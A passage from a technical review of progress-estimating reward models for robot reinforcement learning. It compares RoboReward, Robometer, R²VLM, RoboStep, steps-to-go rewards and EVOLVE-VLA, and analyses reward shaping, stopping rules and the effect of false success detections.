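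The training set has 45,072 scored videos. Most come from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of successful demonstrations, and 7,337 come from RoboArena, where people graded real policies' successful and failed attempts. A person checked every score in the test set of 2,831 videos. On that set, the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robot tasks. All the general models in this comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

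Training on manufactured failures accounts for much of RoboReward's score on this test. When they were left out, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena videos, where the failures are real, leaving out the manufactured ones made almost no difference (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). Lee and colleagues conclude that manufactured failures help a model generalise across robots and scenes. But outside RoboArena, the test failures come from the same editing process as the training failures, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that process.

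The more telling test was on a physical arm, with two tasks that the reward models had not seen. The reinforcement learning algorithm, DSRL, steers a pretrained policy by choosing the random noise from which it generates its movements. Success rates over 20 trials were:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5% | 10% |
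| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |

### Where general models go wrong

Lee and colleagues looked at individual scores to find out why Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 helped so little. In one attempt to open the drawer, the gripper slid off to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a 5. In another, the drawer opened and the model gave a 2. In a third video, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, and the model again gave a 5.

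They then had the model describe the same videos. It named the objects correctly each time but got the decisive moment wrong. For the closed drawer, it described the fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box. For the opened drawer, its description ended before the grasp. For the monkey, it described a placement that the video does not clearly show. The model appears to have filled in what usually happens in such videos.

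In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 vision-language models could estimate progress from a single image. Each model received a demonstration, either as key images or as written steps, and one image from partway through the task. It had to give the percentage of the task completed, or answer that no percentage applied if the image did not match the demonstration. The test has 3,325 such images from 240 robot recordings.

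GPT-5 ordered the images with a rank correlation of 0.89 when the demonstration consisted of pictures, but 0.56 when it consisted of written steps. Written steps are harder because the model has to work out what the scene looks like after each one. In one task, the robot handles a pot lid both early and late, and the two moments differ in whether the pumpkin is still in the pot.

Other models depended heavily on the camera's viewpoint. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, fell from 0.84 to 0.51 when the image came from a different viewpoint than the demonstration. Many models also returned only a few values, such as 0%, 50% and 100%. An estimator that returns 50% for everything between start and finish rewards a missed grasp as much as a firm one. Most models gave a percentage even when the image and the demonstration did not belong together.

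Training on the task helped far more than prompting. With about 45,000 examples, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 0.33 to 0.90 on picture demonstrations. But the test covers tasks in which progress is mostly steady, so it provides little evidence of how these models would score a dropped can.

### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Real failures are hard to use as training data because it is hard to assign them a progress percentage. If a robot grasps a can, drops it and pushes it off the table, no percentage is obviously right, but it is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than a success.

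Robometer, the reward model of Liang and colleagues, learns from such comparisons. Its training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. The model starts from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and minimises the sum of three losses. The progress loss trains it to output t/T for frame t of a successful recording with T frames. The success loss trains a yes-or-no output for each frame. For the preference loss, the model sees two videos and outputs a number z, which gives the probability that the first video is better:

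P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model is trained to pick the better of two videos, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A failed attempt therefore doesn't need a progress percentage as a label, but it must be paired with a better attempt. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task, some show two different tasks with one instruction, and some combine a video with its rewound version. The model receives eight frames of each video, so it can't judge quality by length.

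To test whether comparisons help, Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without them. They evaluated these versions on 976 new recordings from three institutions, using two measures besides VOC. The first, *Kendall's τ*, is the number of pairs of attempts at a task that the model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. The second is the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

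| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changes from row to row, so VOC alone gives little reason to prefer one of these models to another. The model trained only on elapsed time ordered frames almost perfectly, yet it gave failures nearly the same final score as successes. If there are no ties, its τ of 0.31 means that it ranked about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

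Older estimators did poorly on the same recordings. VLAC reached a VOC of 0.17 and a τ of 0.08, and GVL reached 0.21 and 0.19. ReWiND's small network reached 0.51 and 0.01, even after training on Robometer's data. RoboReward 8B did much better, with 0.88 and 0.47. VLAC's result is far below what its developers reported, partly because the scenes were new to it. The two teams also calculate VOC differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

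Robometer also outperformed RoboReward when used for learning on a physical arm. Using DSRL and a pretrained policy, Liang and colleagues raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. They attributed the difference mainly to RoboReward's high scores for attempts that handled the wrong object. Robometer's output also determined when each attempt ended, and a person only had to reset the scene.

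In one of their recordings, which closely matches the soup example, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's estimate rises during the approach and falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. Robometer can still miss the event that mattered when it samples only a few frames from a long task. It also has no access to forces, so it can't distinguish a grip that is about to slip from a firm one.

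### Elapsed time or explicit steps

Even Robometer bases its progress labels for successful videos on elapsed time. A slow approach therefore counts as more progress than the quick closing of the gripper, on which the rest of the task depends. The same situation can also get different labels in different recordings, or even within one. In the soup example, carrying the can at the halfway point is labeled 60% in the smooth demonstration, and both 44% and 70% in the recording with the drop. Because elapsed time always increases, the labels contain no examples of stalled or lost progress.

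Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, use completed steps instead. If k of n steps are complete, and the current one runs from time s to time e, the label at time t is

p = 100 · [k/n + (1/n) · (t − s)/(e − s)]

Every step now counts equally, however long it takes, but within a step the label still increases with elapsed time. The model, R²VLM, processes a video in snippets of a few seconds and updates a written list of finished and unfinished steps after each one. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on simulated household tasks from ALFRED and 19.3 points on real videos of people from the Ego4D collection.

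The R²VLM paper also reports that elapsed-time labels can make a policy worse. It compares a simple ALFRED policy with versions that also learned to predict progress. In familiar rooms, the original policy completed 2.4% of tasks, the version trained with elapsed-time labels 2.1%, and the version trained with R²VLM's estimates 3.4%. In unfamiliar rooms, all three completed 0.2% or less. This is weak evidence because the policy performed poorly, the drop from 2.4% to 2.1% is tiny, and the first two figures come from the original ALFRED paper rather than from new runs. The experiment also used progress as an extra training target, not as a reward.

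R²VLM served as a reward in a separate simulated experiment, where it raised the share of completed tasks from 42% to 50%. A reward given only for finished steps left the share at 42%. The experiment did not test a reward based on elapsed time.

Labelling progress by elapsed time requires no annotation, because the labels can be computed from any successful video. This is how VLAC could learn from thousands of hours of video and Robometer from a million recordings. R²VLM needs the start and end of every step marked. Robometer's results also suggest that comparisons with failures can correct much of the error in time-based labels, without anyone marking steps. Time-based labels are probably the better choice for a developer with a large pool of unannotated video, though marking the steps may be worth the work for a few long tasks with clear stages.

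*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step of a task separately instead of estimating an overall percentage. Other reward models that recognise stages, such as SARM2, usually convert the stages back into one number. In RoboStep, a language model splits the task into steps and writes a reward function for each. A pointer records the current step, and only that step's reward is active. When a vision-language model classifies the step as complete from camera images, the pointer moves to the next step and the policy receives a one-time bonus.

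On 75 simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch succeeded 49.0% of the time with RoboStep's rewards, 8.1% with RoboReward's, and 4.4% with Robometer's. Neither RoboReward nor Robometer did better than a reward for final success alone, which gave 8.8%. The comparison favors RoboStep because its reward functions use object positions from the simulator, while the other models had only images. Robometer and RoboReward did well at improving pretrained policies, but learning from scratch is much harder.

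A more controlled experiment used the same reward functions on a smaller set of tasks and activated them either one at a time or all at once. It used the simulator's own data to determine when a step was complete. When the policy also received the number of the current step, success was 67.8% with one at a time and 42.8% with all at once. Without that number, success was 46.9% and 40.2%. So most of the benefit of activating the reward functions one at a time appeared only when the policy also received the step number.

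Explicit steps also give a clear way to handle a drop, by moving the pointer back. Zhang, Yi and colleagues disturbed policies in the middle of simulated tasks without having trained them to recover. The policies still finished 76.0% of the time when the vision-language model could correct the pointer, compared with 1.5% when the pointer could only move forward.

The method depends on the judgment that a step is complete, and wrongly accepting an unfinished step does far more harm than wrongly rejecting a completed one. In simulation, Zhang, Yi and colleagues deliberately added errors to this judgment. The success rate fell from 94.0% to 66.0% when it wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished steps. After a wrong rejection, the robot stays on the same step and a later check can correct the error. A wrong acceptance gives the robot a bonus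 for work it has not done and starts rewarding it for the next step. Frequent checks create more chances for wrong acceptances, which may be why one set of tasks had a success rate of 31.4% with a check every 128 time steps and only 12.7% with a check every 16.

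## From progress estimates to rewards and stopping decisions

To train a policy on progress estimates, a developer has to choose how to reward each step. The reward could be the current estimate or the change in the estimate since the previous step. If it is the current estimate, the policy may get the most total reward by never finishing the task.

### Paying for the level or for the change

Suppose a rollout of the soup task can last 200 steps and ends early if the robot succeeds. One robot gains 0.01 of progress per step and puts the can in the basket at step 100. If the reward at each step is the current progress estimate, this robot receives 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 1.00 = 50.5 in total. Another robot works at the same pace until progress reaches 0.9, then holds the can over the basket for the remaining 110 steps. It receives about 41 before it stops and 99 while it waits, for a total of about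 140.

If rollouts continued after success, the steady robot would receive a reward of 1.0 on each of the last 100 steps, for a total of 150.5. Finishing would then yield slightly more reward than waiting, but a modest risk of fumbling the release would cancel the advantage.

*Dejavu* (2025) describes the same weakness in a reward based on resemblance to stored successful experience. A robot could find a similar-looking pose and keep "vibrating in place". *Dejavu* therefore splits the reward into parts that favour movement towards the stored outcome and discourage idling and delay.

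Paying for the change removes the incentive to wait. The reward is

rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

and over a rollout of T steps it adds up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_T₋₁) = p_T − p₀

Each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only the first and last. This is called a telescoping sum. The steady robot now earns 1.0, and the waiting robot earns 0.9 whether it waits 10 steps or 110. A robot that drops the can and picks it up again loses some reward and then regains the same amount.

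The cancellation requires losses to count as much as gains. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward design, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

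Discounting complicates the sum. When training discounts later rewards by γ, the plain differences no longer cancel completely. For a rollout that never ends, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive a return of

−p₀ + (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

The second term is a weighted average of future progress, so part of the reward again depends on the level of progress. Waiting at 0.9 gives an average of 0.9, and finishing raises it to 1.0, so finishing is better if it is safe. The formula therefore doesn't fully support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the policy will prefer to stagnate in a state with high progress.

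Rewarding changes in progress can discourage a robot from finishing a task when the last step is risky. Suppose a robot at 0.9 progress can release the can, which either completes the task or drops the can out of reach, at 0.4 progress. Success adds 0.1 and failure subtracts 0.5, so releasing the can raises the expected reward only if it works more than five times in six. A reward for success alone would favour trying however small the chance of success, because a robot that waits forever earns nothing. The robot would be this cautious even without discounting, because any reward for the change in progress favours high average final progress, which is not quite the same as a high success rate.

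Tan and colleagues saw stagnation on physical robots. Without their corrected reward, the robots reached nearly finished states and stayed there, succeeding 41.3% of the time on three tasks, compared with 85.0% for the full method. The corrected reward also adds a separate bonus for completing the task, which may account for much of the difference.

### When an added reward leaves the task unchanged

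*Reward shaping* means adding a reward that guides learning to the reward that defines the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when this is safe. Their theorem assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. If R is the reward that defines the task, every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and the reverse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the other half of the theorem: if an added reward on transitions has to be safe for every possible task and environment, it must have this form.

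The proof is another telescoping sum. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the term. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀ and so doesn't change their ranking. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

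The theorem therefore has four main conditions. A separate reward must define the task, the shaping term must use the same γ as training, the potential must depend only on the state, and the potential must leave no policy-dependent remainder when a rollout ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that later work relaxed the state-only condition to let the potential change over time.

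A robot that learns only from estimated progress usually has no separate task reward. If its progress reward met all the theorem's other conditions, every policy would earn −Φ(s₀) and none would be better than another. A progress reward can define a task on its own only because it breaks one of those conditions. The undiscounted rewards sum to p_T − p₀, and the information about success is in the final estimate, p_T, which the theorem requires to be zero or the same for every policy. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that such a reward leads to success, because that depends on whether p_T is right.

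*Event2Reward* (2026) follows the theorem more closely. It adds the discounted change in predicted progress to a reward from the environment and assigns zero potential to final states. Errors in the progress model can then slow learning, but in principle they don't change which policy is best. Tan and colleagues use the same shaping term, but their completion reward comes from the progress model, which gives a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The guarantee therefore applies to the model's completion reward, so if the model classifies a near miss as success, shaping preserves the optimal policy for that incorrect reward.

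Time limits break the ending condition even when a true task reward exists. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that cutting off a rollout after H steps leaves a remainder of γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on the final state. For H = 100, γᴴ is about 0.00003 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but 0.37 when it is 0.99, so the same time limit can be harmless or distorting depending on γ.

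*Tev* (2026), a study of software agents, bounds this distortion. Its reward adds λ times the final progress to a score for passing the task. With λ = 0.25, the combined reward can favour the less successful of two policies only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points and the less successful policy's failures end almost complete while the other's end near the start. But when every attempt in a group fails, the reward depends only on progress. According to *Tev*, this is safe because its progress measure is exact, unlike a robot's learned estimate.

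Learned estimates can also let a robot earn reward without making progress, in two ways. First, cameras show only part of the physical state, so moving the arm in front of the basket may change the estimate without moving the can. The sum still telescopes to a final value, but the robot can raise that value by changing what the camera sees. Second, a model that predicts changes directly, as VLAC does, may predict +0.3 for one movement and −0.2 for its exact reversal. A robot could then gain 0.1 from each round trip. Subtracting two separately estimated levels avoids this round-trip problem, even if the levels are inaccurate.

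### Steps-to-go as a reward

During the imitation stage, Ghasemipour and colleagues also train their model to predict k, the number of steps from each observation to a goal that the recording later reaches. The loss for this prediction is

−log p(k | oₜ, g)

The model outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, or for each short range of steps. The average of this distribution, d(o, g), is the estimated distance to the goal in time steps. The reward for an action is the reduction in that distance:

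rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

A step that brings the estimate from 40 to 38 earns 2, and a drop that raises it from 40 to 70 costs 30.

In one recorded attempt to insert a peg into a socket, the estimate rose when the robot dropped the peg and stayed high after the robot picked it up at a bad angle. When the robot dropped the peg again, the estimate fell, because the robot could now grasp it properly. A rule that penalised every drop would have wrongly penalised this second one. In another attempt, the socket began to slip from the left gripper. The distribution immediately split between a quick save and various longer recoveries, although the slip was barely visible from one wrist camera and invisible from the other cameras.

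Ghasemipour and colleagues also relate their reward to potential-based shaping. Let V(o) = −d(o, g). This is the demonstrator's expected return, without discounting, if every step before the goal costs 1. The reward then splits into two parts:

rₜ = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)]

The part in brackets, the shaping reward, has the form the theorem requires. The rest is the *core reward*, which determines what the policy is trained to do. With their discount factor of 0.9, a step from 40 to 38 has a core reward of −3.8 and a shaping reward of +5.8, which sum to 2.

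The core reward depends on the level of progress, but it is negative. At each step it equals minus one tenth of the remaining distance, so the policy does best by getting close to the goal quickly. A robot that hovers two steps from the goal receives a core reward of −0.2 and a shaping reward of +0.2 at each step. These cancel, as the telescoping sum requires, so the robot gains nothing by waiting and misses the reward for finishing.

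V is high in situations from which demonstrators finished quickly, so the reward tends to keep the policy in situations they handled well. The policy can still outperform the demonstrators. In a simple navigation task, the demonstrations passed through five waypoints on the way to the target. The cloned policy copied these detours, but practice with the steps-to-go reward soon made its paths nearly direct.

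The reward also meets the ending condition when an attempt succeeds, because V is zero at the goal. A failed attempt ends with a nonzero V, which leaves a remainder. For an action taken 20 steps before the cutoff, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces this remainder to about 12% of its undiscounted value, so the remainder mainly affects the last few actions.

### The training loop

Practice starts with two copies of the model from the imitation stage, one used as the policy and the other frozen as the reward model. The copies may come from different points in training, because the model's predictions of actions and of steps-to-go are best at different times. For the insertion task, the policy needed at least ten times as much training as one would expect from its imitation loss on held-out data.

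Each round then works as follows:

1. The system selects an instruction, and the policy attempts the task.
2. The attempt ends when the success detector fires, the time limit runs out or the operator stops it.
3. The frozen copy estimates steps-to-go for every observation, and the system computes the rewards and discounted returns.
4. Once there is enough data for 16 updates with 64 time steps each, the policy trains with the REINFORCE loss.
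5. The system discards the remaining data, and the updated policy collects new attempts.

Discarding old data requires more robot time but ensures that the returns come from a recent version of the policy. The method also doesn't need to train a *value function*, a model that predicts the return from each situation. The return already contains −V(oₜ), so it measures improvement over the starting estimate. This reduces the random variation that usually makes REINFORCE slow.

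### What practice with steps-to-go achieved

The main experiments used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes coloured blocks across a board to follow instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". On physical robots, practice raised success from about 62–63% to 87–88%. The extra episodes amounted to about 3% of the block-to-block episodes in the full demonstration dataset. Each experiment took about 20 hours on three or four robots, while the operator put back fallen blocks and shuffled the boards.

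The researchers ran this experiment with 20% and with 80% of the demonstrations, and the success rates were nearly the same. A small amount of practice improved the cloned policy by about 25 percentage points, far more than quadrupling the demonstrations did. In simulation, the policy started with 10% of the demonstrations and a 45% success rate. Using 10% more robot time for practice raised success to 75%, while using eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

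The hardest test replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the robot demonstrations. A banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, so the robot needed a different way of pushing. In about eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%, and the policy learned to push at the middle or the tips. The policy had already practised with blocks, so the experiment shows only that practice can extend an existing skill to a new object.

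Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested how much the reward model benefits from pretraining. In this simulated experiment, every policy started from PaLI, a vision-language model pretrained on images and text together, and only the initial weights of the reward model varied. Starting the reward model from PaLI worked best, followed by vision and language parts pretrained separately, and then by random weights. A PaLI reward model trained on 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than the separately pretrained parts trained on 80%. With random weights and few demonstrations, practice hardly helped. Because the policies started the same, the differences must come from the quality of the reward.

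In the simulated insertion task, the robot learned from both self-generated rewards and a small bonus, which the researchers added whenever the simulator's true success condition was met. The bonus was needed because the peg had to reach the far end of the socket, which none of the cameras could show. With the bonus, a policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes outperformed one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A physical robot would have needed another sensor to supply the bonus.

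The researchers also observed that success rates could fall after peaking if practice continued, and they call for better rules for when to end training. In the simulated block experiments, they stopped when the success rate appeared to level off. A deployed robot would need independent evaluation to detect this plateau.

### Updating the policy during an attempt

Ghasemipour and colleagues update the policy between attempts, whereas TT-VLA, the method in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (ACL 2026), updates it during an attempt. After each action, a frozen copy of VLAC estimates progress, pₜ, and the reward is the change since the previous estimate, pₜ − pₜ₋₁. Every eight steps, TT-VLA adjusts a small set of weights added to the policy, limiting each change much as GRPO does. Each episode starts from the original policy, so neither improvements nor mistakes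 carry over.

GRPO would not work here because a physical robot can't restore a half-finished scene to an earlier state and try again. A single episode also provides too little data to train a value function. TT-VLA therefore sets γ to zero, so an action's reward is only the immediate change in estimated progress. For the rest of the episode, the robot is more likely to repeat actions that raised the estimate and less likely to repeat those that lowered it.

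TT-VLA's immediate rewards give quick feedback but undervalue useful setbacks. For example, releasing a badly held object can lower estimated progress at first and allow a better grasp ten steps later, but TT-VLA counts only the initial loss. Counting later rewards didn't help in its tests, though. When a policy called OpenVLA worked on an unfamiliar table, its success rate was 57.1% with immediate rewards and 55.0% with a standard method that also counts later ones. The paper suggests that including later rewards sometimes gave credit to ineffective actions.

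The simulated tests covered four policies on 15 variations of a pick-and-place task, with 240 trials for each combination. The success rate rose in 56 of the 60 combinations and fell in none, but most gains were only a few percentage points. The largest gain came when OpenVLA had to choose between two receptacles, where its success rate rose from 20.4% to 29.6%. With 240 trials, a gain of two or three points on one task could easily be chance. The consistency across tasks is better evidence. However, the researchers chose the learning rate from several values, and if they based that choice on the same tests, the gains would be somewhat inflated.

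The paper reports improvement over OpenVLA on a physical arm, across nine tasks with ten trials each. In one trial, the gripper carried a banana away from the plate, then turned back and placed it correctly. The reward should encourage this kind of recovery, but one recording can't show that the original policy would have failed.

All TT-VLA episodes in these tests lasted a fixed 160 steps. The method has a reward for every action but no rule for deciding that the task is done.

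### Deciding when to stop

A reward compares actions, and small errors in it may average out over many rollouts. A decision to stop depends on one moment and can't be undone within the attempt. The simplest success detector applies a threshold to an existing estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues declare success when

d(o, g) ≤ s

where s is a very small number of steps. They found this much more reliable than training the model to give a separate yes-or-no answer. One possible reason is that d is an average over all predicted outcomes. If the model assigns a 90% probability to finishing in one step and 10% to a recovery of 40 steps, d is 4.9, and a threshold of two steps doesn't fire.

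Any threshold above zero steps remaining can trigger slightly early. A robot holding the soup can over the basket may be two steps from success, but it has not yet released the can. Progress thresholds have the same problem. Tan and colleagues give each subtask an equal share of progress, so in a task with five subtasks, a threshold of 0.95 can trigger when the last one is only three-quarters complete. Bai and colleagues also stop at a progress threshold, after smoothing the estimates.

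Liang and colleagues instead look for falling or stalled progress in Robometer's estimates. They classify an attempt as successful if the model predicts success or if they find no fall or stall, so a failed attempt that shows neither in the estimates counts as a success.

Stopping too early and stopping too late cause different problems. If the detector ends an attempt while the can is still in the gripper, the robot doesn't practise releasing it. The attempt also counts as a success, so training reinforces the actions that led to the false detection. Later attempts may then reach the same unfinished state more often, giving the robot even fewer chances to learn to release the can.

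A late stop wastes time and may let the robot knock the can back out of the basket. It also fills the training data with images of a robot at rest. If the robot succeeds at step 100 and the rollout runs to step 300, two-thirds of the recorded steps come after the task was done. If the detector misses the success entirely, the rollout may count as a failure. These errors slow learning, but the robot has at least practised the whole task. In the simulated RoboStep experiment, wrongly accepting unfinished steps did far more damage than wrongly rejecting finished ones, which also suggests that early stops are usually worse.

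Stopping decisions matter even when no model is being trained. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a vision-language model, the planner, gives a VLA model one instruction at a time. They compared three rules for when the planner should take over again: a fixed timer, a success detector, and a duration that the planner predicted in advance. In simulation, the success detector performed consistently well, while predicted durations did worst, probably because the VLA model's execution time varies. Large detection errors hurt performance, but moderate ones had little effect. The detector had access to the simulator's internal state, so a camera-based detector might do worse. A fixed timer of four to eight seconds was a reasonable substitute for the success detector.

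The stopping rule can also make a detector look better than it is. *EgoOddball* (2026) used 480 simulated episodes to test a failure detector that relied only on elapsed time. When all the episodes had the same length, it flagged none of them. When the same episodes ended at success, it caught every failure and wrongly flagged only 11% of the successes, because successful episodes were now shorter and a long episode was probably a failure. In a second test with another policy, the same change raised the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures from 50% to 96.5%. A detector's score therefore means little unless the test controls for episode length.

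### How many marked successes are real

Tan and colleagues tested how accurately models judged success in 180 physical attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third of the attempts succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. Their reward model judged 92.8% of the attempts correctly with several camera views and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also reached 83.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1%. These two general models, both from 2025, often mistook near misses for successes.

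The harm from such errors depends on how often the policy succeeds, as with Schaffer and colleagues' 2% target. Suppose a more accurate detector marks 95% of successes and 5% of failures as successful, and the policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector would mark 95 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures as successful. About a third of the 140 attempts marked successful would therefore be failures.

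The table compares this case with two other success rates:

| True success rate | Real successes marked, per 1,000 attempts | Failures marked as successes | Failures among marked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |

The same detector could therefore be good enough to refine a competent policy but nearly useless for teaching a new task. Recognising more of the real successes would hardly help. If only 10% of attempts succeeded and the detector caught all of them, 31% of the attempts it marked as successes would still be failures. To reduce that share to 5%, it would have to mark only about 0.6% of failures as successes.

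These rates apply to whole attempts. A detector that can end a rollout at any moment has many chances to make a mistake. If it checked 300 images and each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would end about 26% of failed attempts and label them successes. Errors on neighbouring images are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a developer who measures accuracy on single images can still greatly underestimate how many failed attempts will pass as successes.

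Finding the false successes afterwards is difficult because the robot's own check has already accepted them. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined this problem in two simulated tasks, using only episodes that the robot had marked as successful. The robot's motion readings could help separate real successes from false ones, but only through velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noise-free simulator can measure and a physical robot's sensors cannot.

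## Smoothing noisy progress estimates

Many false stops and misplaced rewards come from an error in a single estimate, so one remedy is to combine several. This reduces random errors, which differ from one estimate to the next, but not systematic errors, which the estimator repeats in similar situations.

### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose a robot is 60% of the way through a task and the estimator's random errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of n independent estimates has a standard deviation of 20/√n, which is 10 points for four estimates and 5 for sixteen. If the estimator also overestimates progress in this kind of situation by 30 points, more estimates bring the average closer to 90% rather than to the true 60%.

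The errors in estimates from neighbouring camera images are correlated, because a shadow or an arm in front of the gripper affects all of them. If the errors on any two images have a correlation of 0.5, the average of sixteen estimates still has a standard deviation of about 15 points, and averaging more images cannot bring it below 14.

Training also averages out some of the noise, because each policy update combines many rollouts. Random errors in the reward therefore mostly slow learning. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which these errors increase, so real differences between attempts count for less. When the errors have the same variance as the true rewards, real differences keep about 71% of their weight.

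A systematic error is harmless if it is the same for every attempt in a group. If a critic overrates every attempt by 20 points, for example, GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group mean. Errors that depend on what the robot does are harmful because they change which behavior is reinforced. If a critic overrates only empty-handed trips to the basket, each update makes those trips more likely, and collecting more rollouts doesn't fix this.

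Smoothing matters even more for stopping decisions, because each check is another chance of a false stop. If true progress is 80%, the threshold is 95%, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a single estimate crosses the threshold about 7% of the time. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false stop is about 50%. Halving the standard deviation reduces that chance to about 1%.

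### How EVOLVE-VLA scores a rollout

EVOLVE-VLA (Bai and colleagues, December 2025) is meant to make a noisy critic usable both for rewards and for deciding when to stop. Its policy is the symbol-predicting OpenVLA-OFT, and its critic is a frozen copy of VLAC. (A version of the VLAC paper appeared at the ICML 2026 conference as *A Generalist Pair-wise Progress Critic Model for Vision-Language-Action Robots*.) All experiments took place in the LIBERO simulator.

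For each task, the policy makes several attempts from the same starting state, choosing actions with extra randomness so that the attempts differ. An attempt ends when estimated progress passes a threshold or the time limit runs out. GRPO then compares the attempts' rewards and updates the policy. The simulator's success check measures the results but supplies no reward.

The simplest reward would come from one comparison between the first and last images. Bai and colleagues found this unreliable on long tasks, where a superficial change in the picture can mislead the critic and intermediate steps can go unnoticed. EVOLVE-VLA therefore stores a *milestone frame* at a fixed interval, for example every 64 time steps, and compares later images with the most recent one. Each comparison gives a critic value c between −100 and 100. Comparisons between milestones help detect completion, and the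 comparison at each new milestone updates a running total by the same rule that VLAC's developers use, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

vᵢ = vᵢ₋₁ + (100 − vᵢ₋₁) · cᵢ/100, with v₀ = 0

A value of +40 closes 40% of the remaining gap to completion, and −20 widens the gap by 20%. Four milestones might go like this:

| Milestone | Critic value | Calculation | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | 0 + 100 × 0.30 | 30% |
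| 2 | +40 | 30 + 70 × 0.40 | 58% |
| 3 | −20 | 58 − 42 × 0.20 | 49.6% |
| 4 | +50 | 49.6 + 50.4 × 0.50 | 74.8% |

If the rollout ended there, its reward would be 0.748. (At a milestone, the printed index selects the current image as its own reference. The rule makes sense only if the comparison there uses the previous milestone.)

### What the rule does to errors and setbacks

Several consequences follow from the printed formula by simple arithmetic, although the paper does not draw them. Subtracting both sides from 100 shows that each critic value multiplies the remaining gap by (1 − cᵢ/100). After k milestones,

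100 − v_k = 100 · (1 − c₁/100) · (1 − c₂/100) · … · (1 − c_k/100)

In the example, the gap is 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 25.2. The same four critic values would give the same reward in any order.

The formula chains comparisons of different stretches of the rollout instead of averaging repeated estimates of one quantity, so a small systematic error compounds. If a robot does nothing and the critic gives +10 at each of eight milestones, the total reaches 57%, while a single comparison of the first and last images with the same error would give 10%. Random errors also accumulate. If each comparison had a standard deviation of 10, the idle robot's total would have a standard deviation of about 29 points after eight milestones.

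Accumulation can still reduce error overall, because comparing images 64 steps apart may be much easier for the critic than comparing the start with the end. The rule also damps errors late in a task. At 90% progress, an error of 20 in the critic value moves the total by only 2 points. Bai and colleagues value this damping because it keeps overly negative critic values from erasing the progress estimate.

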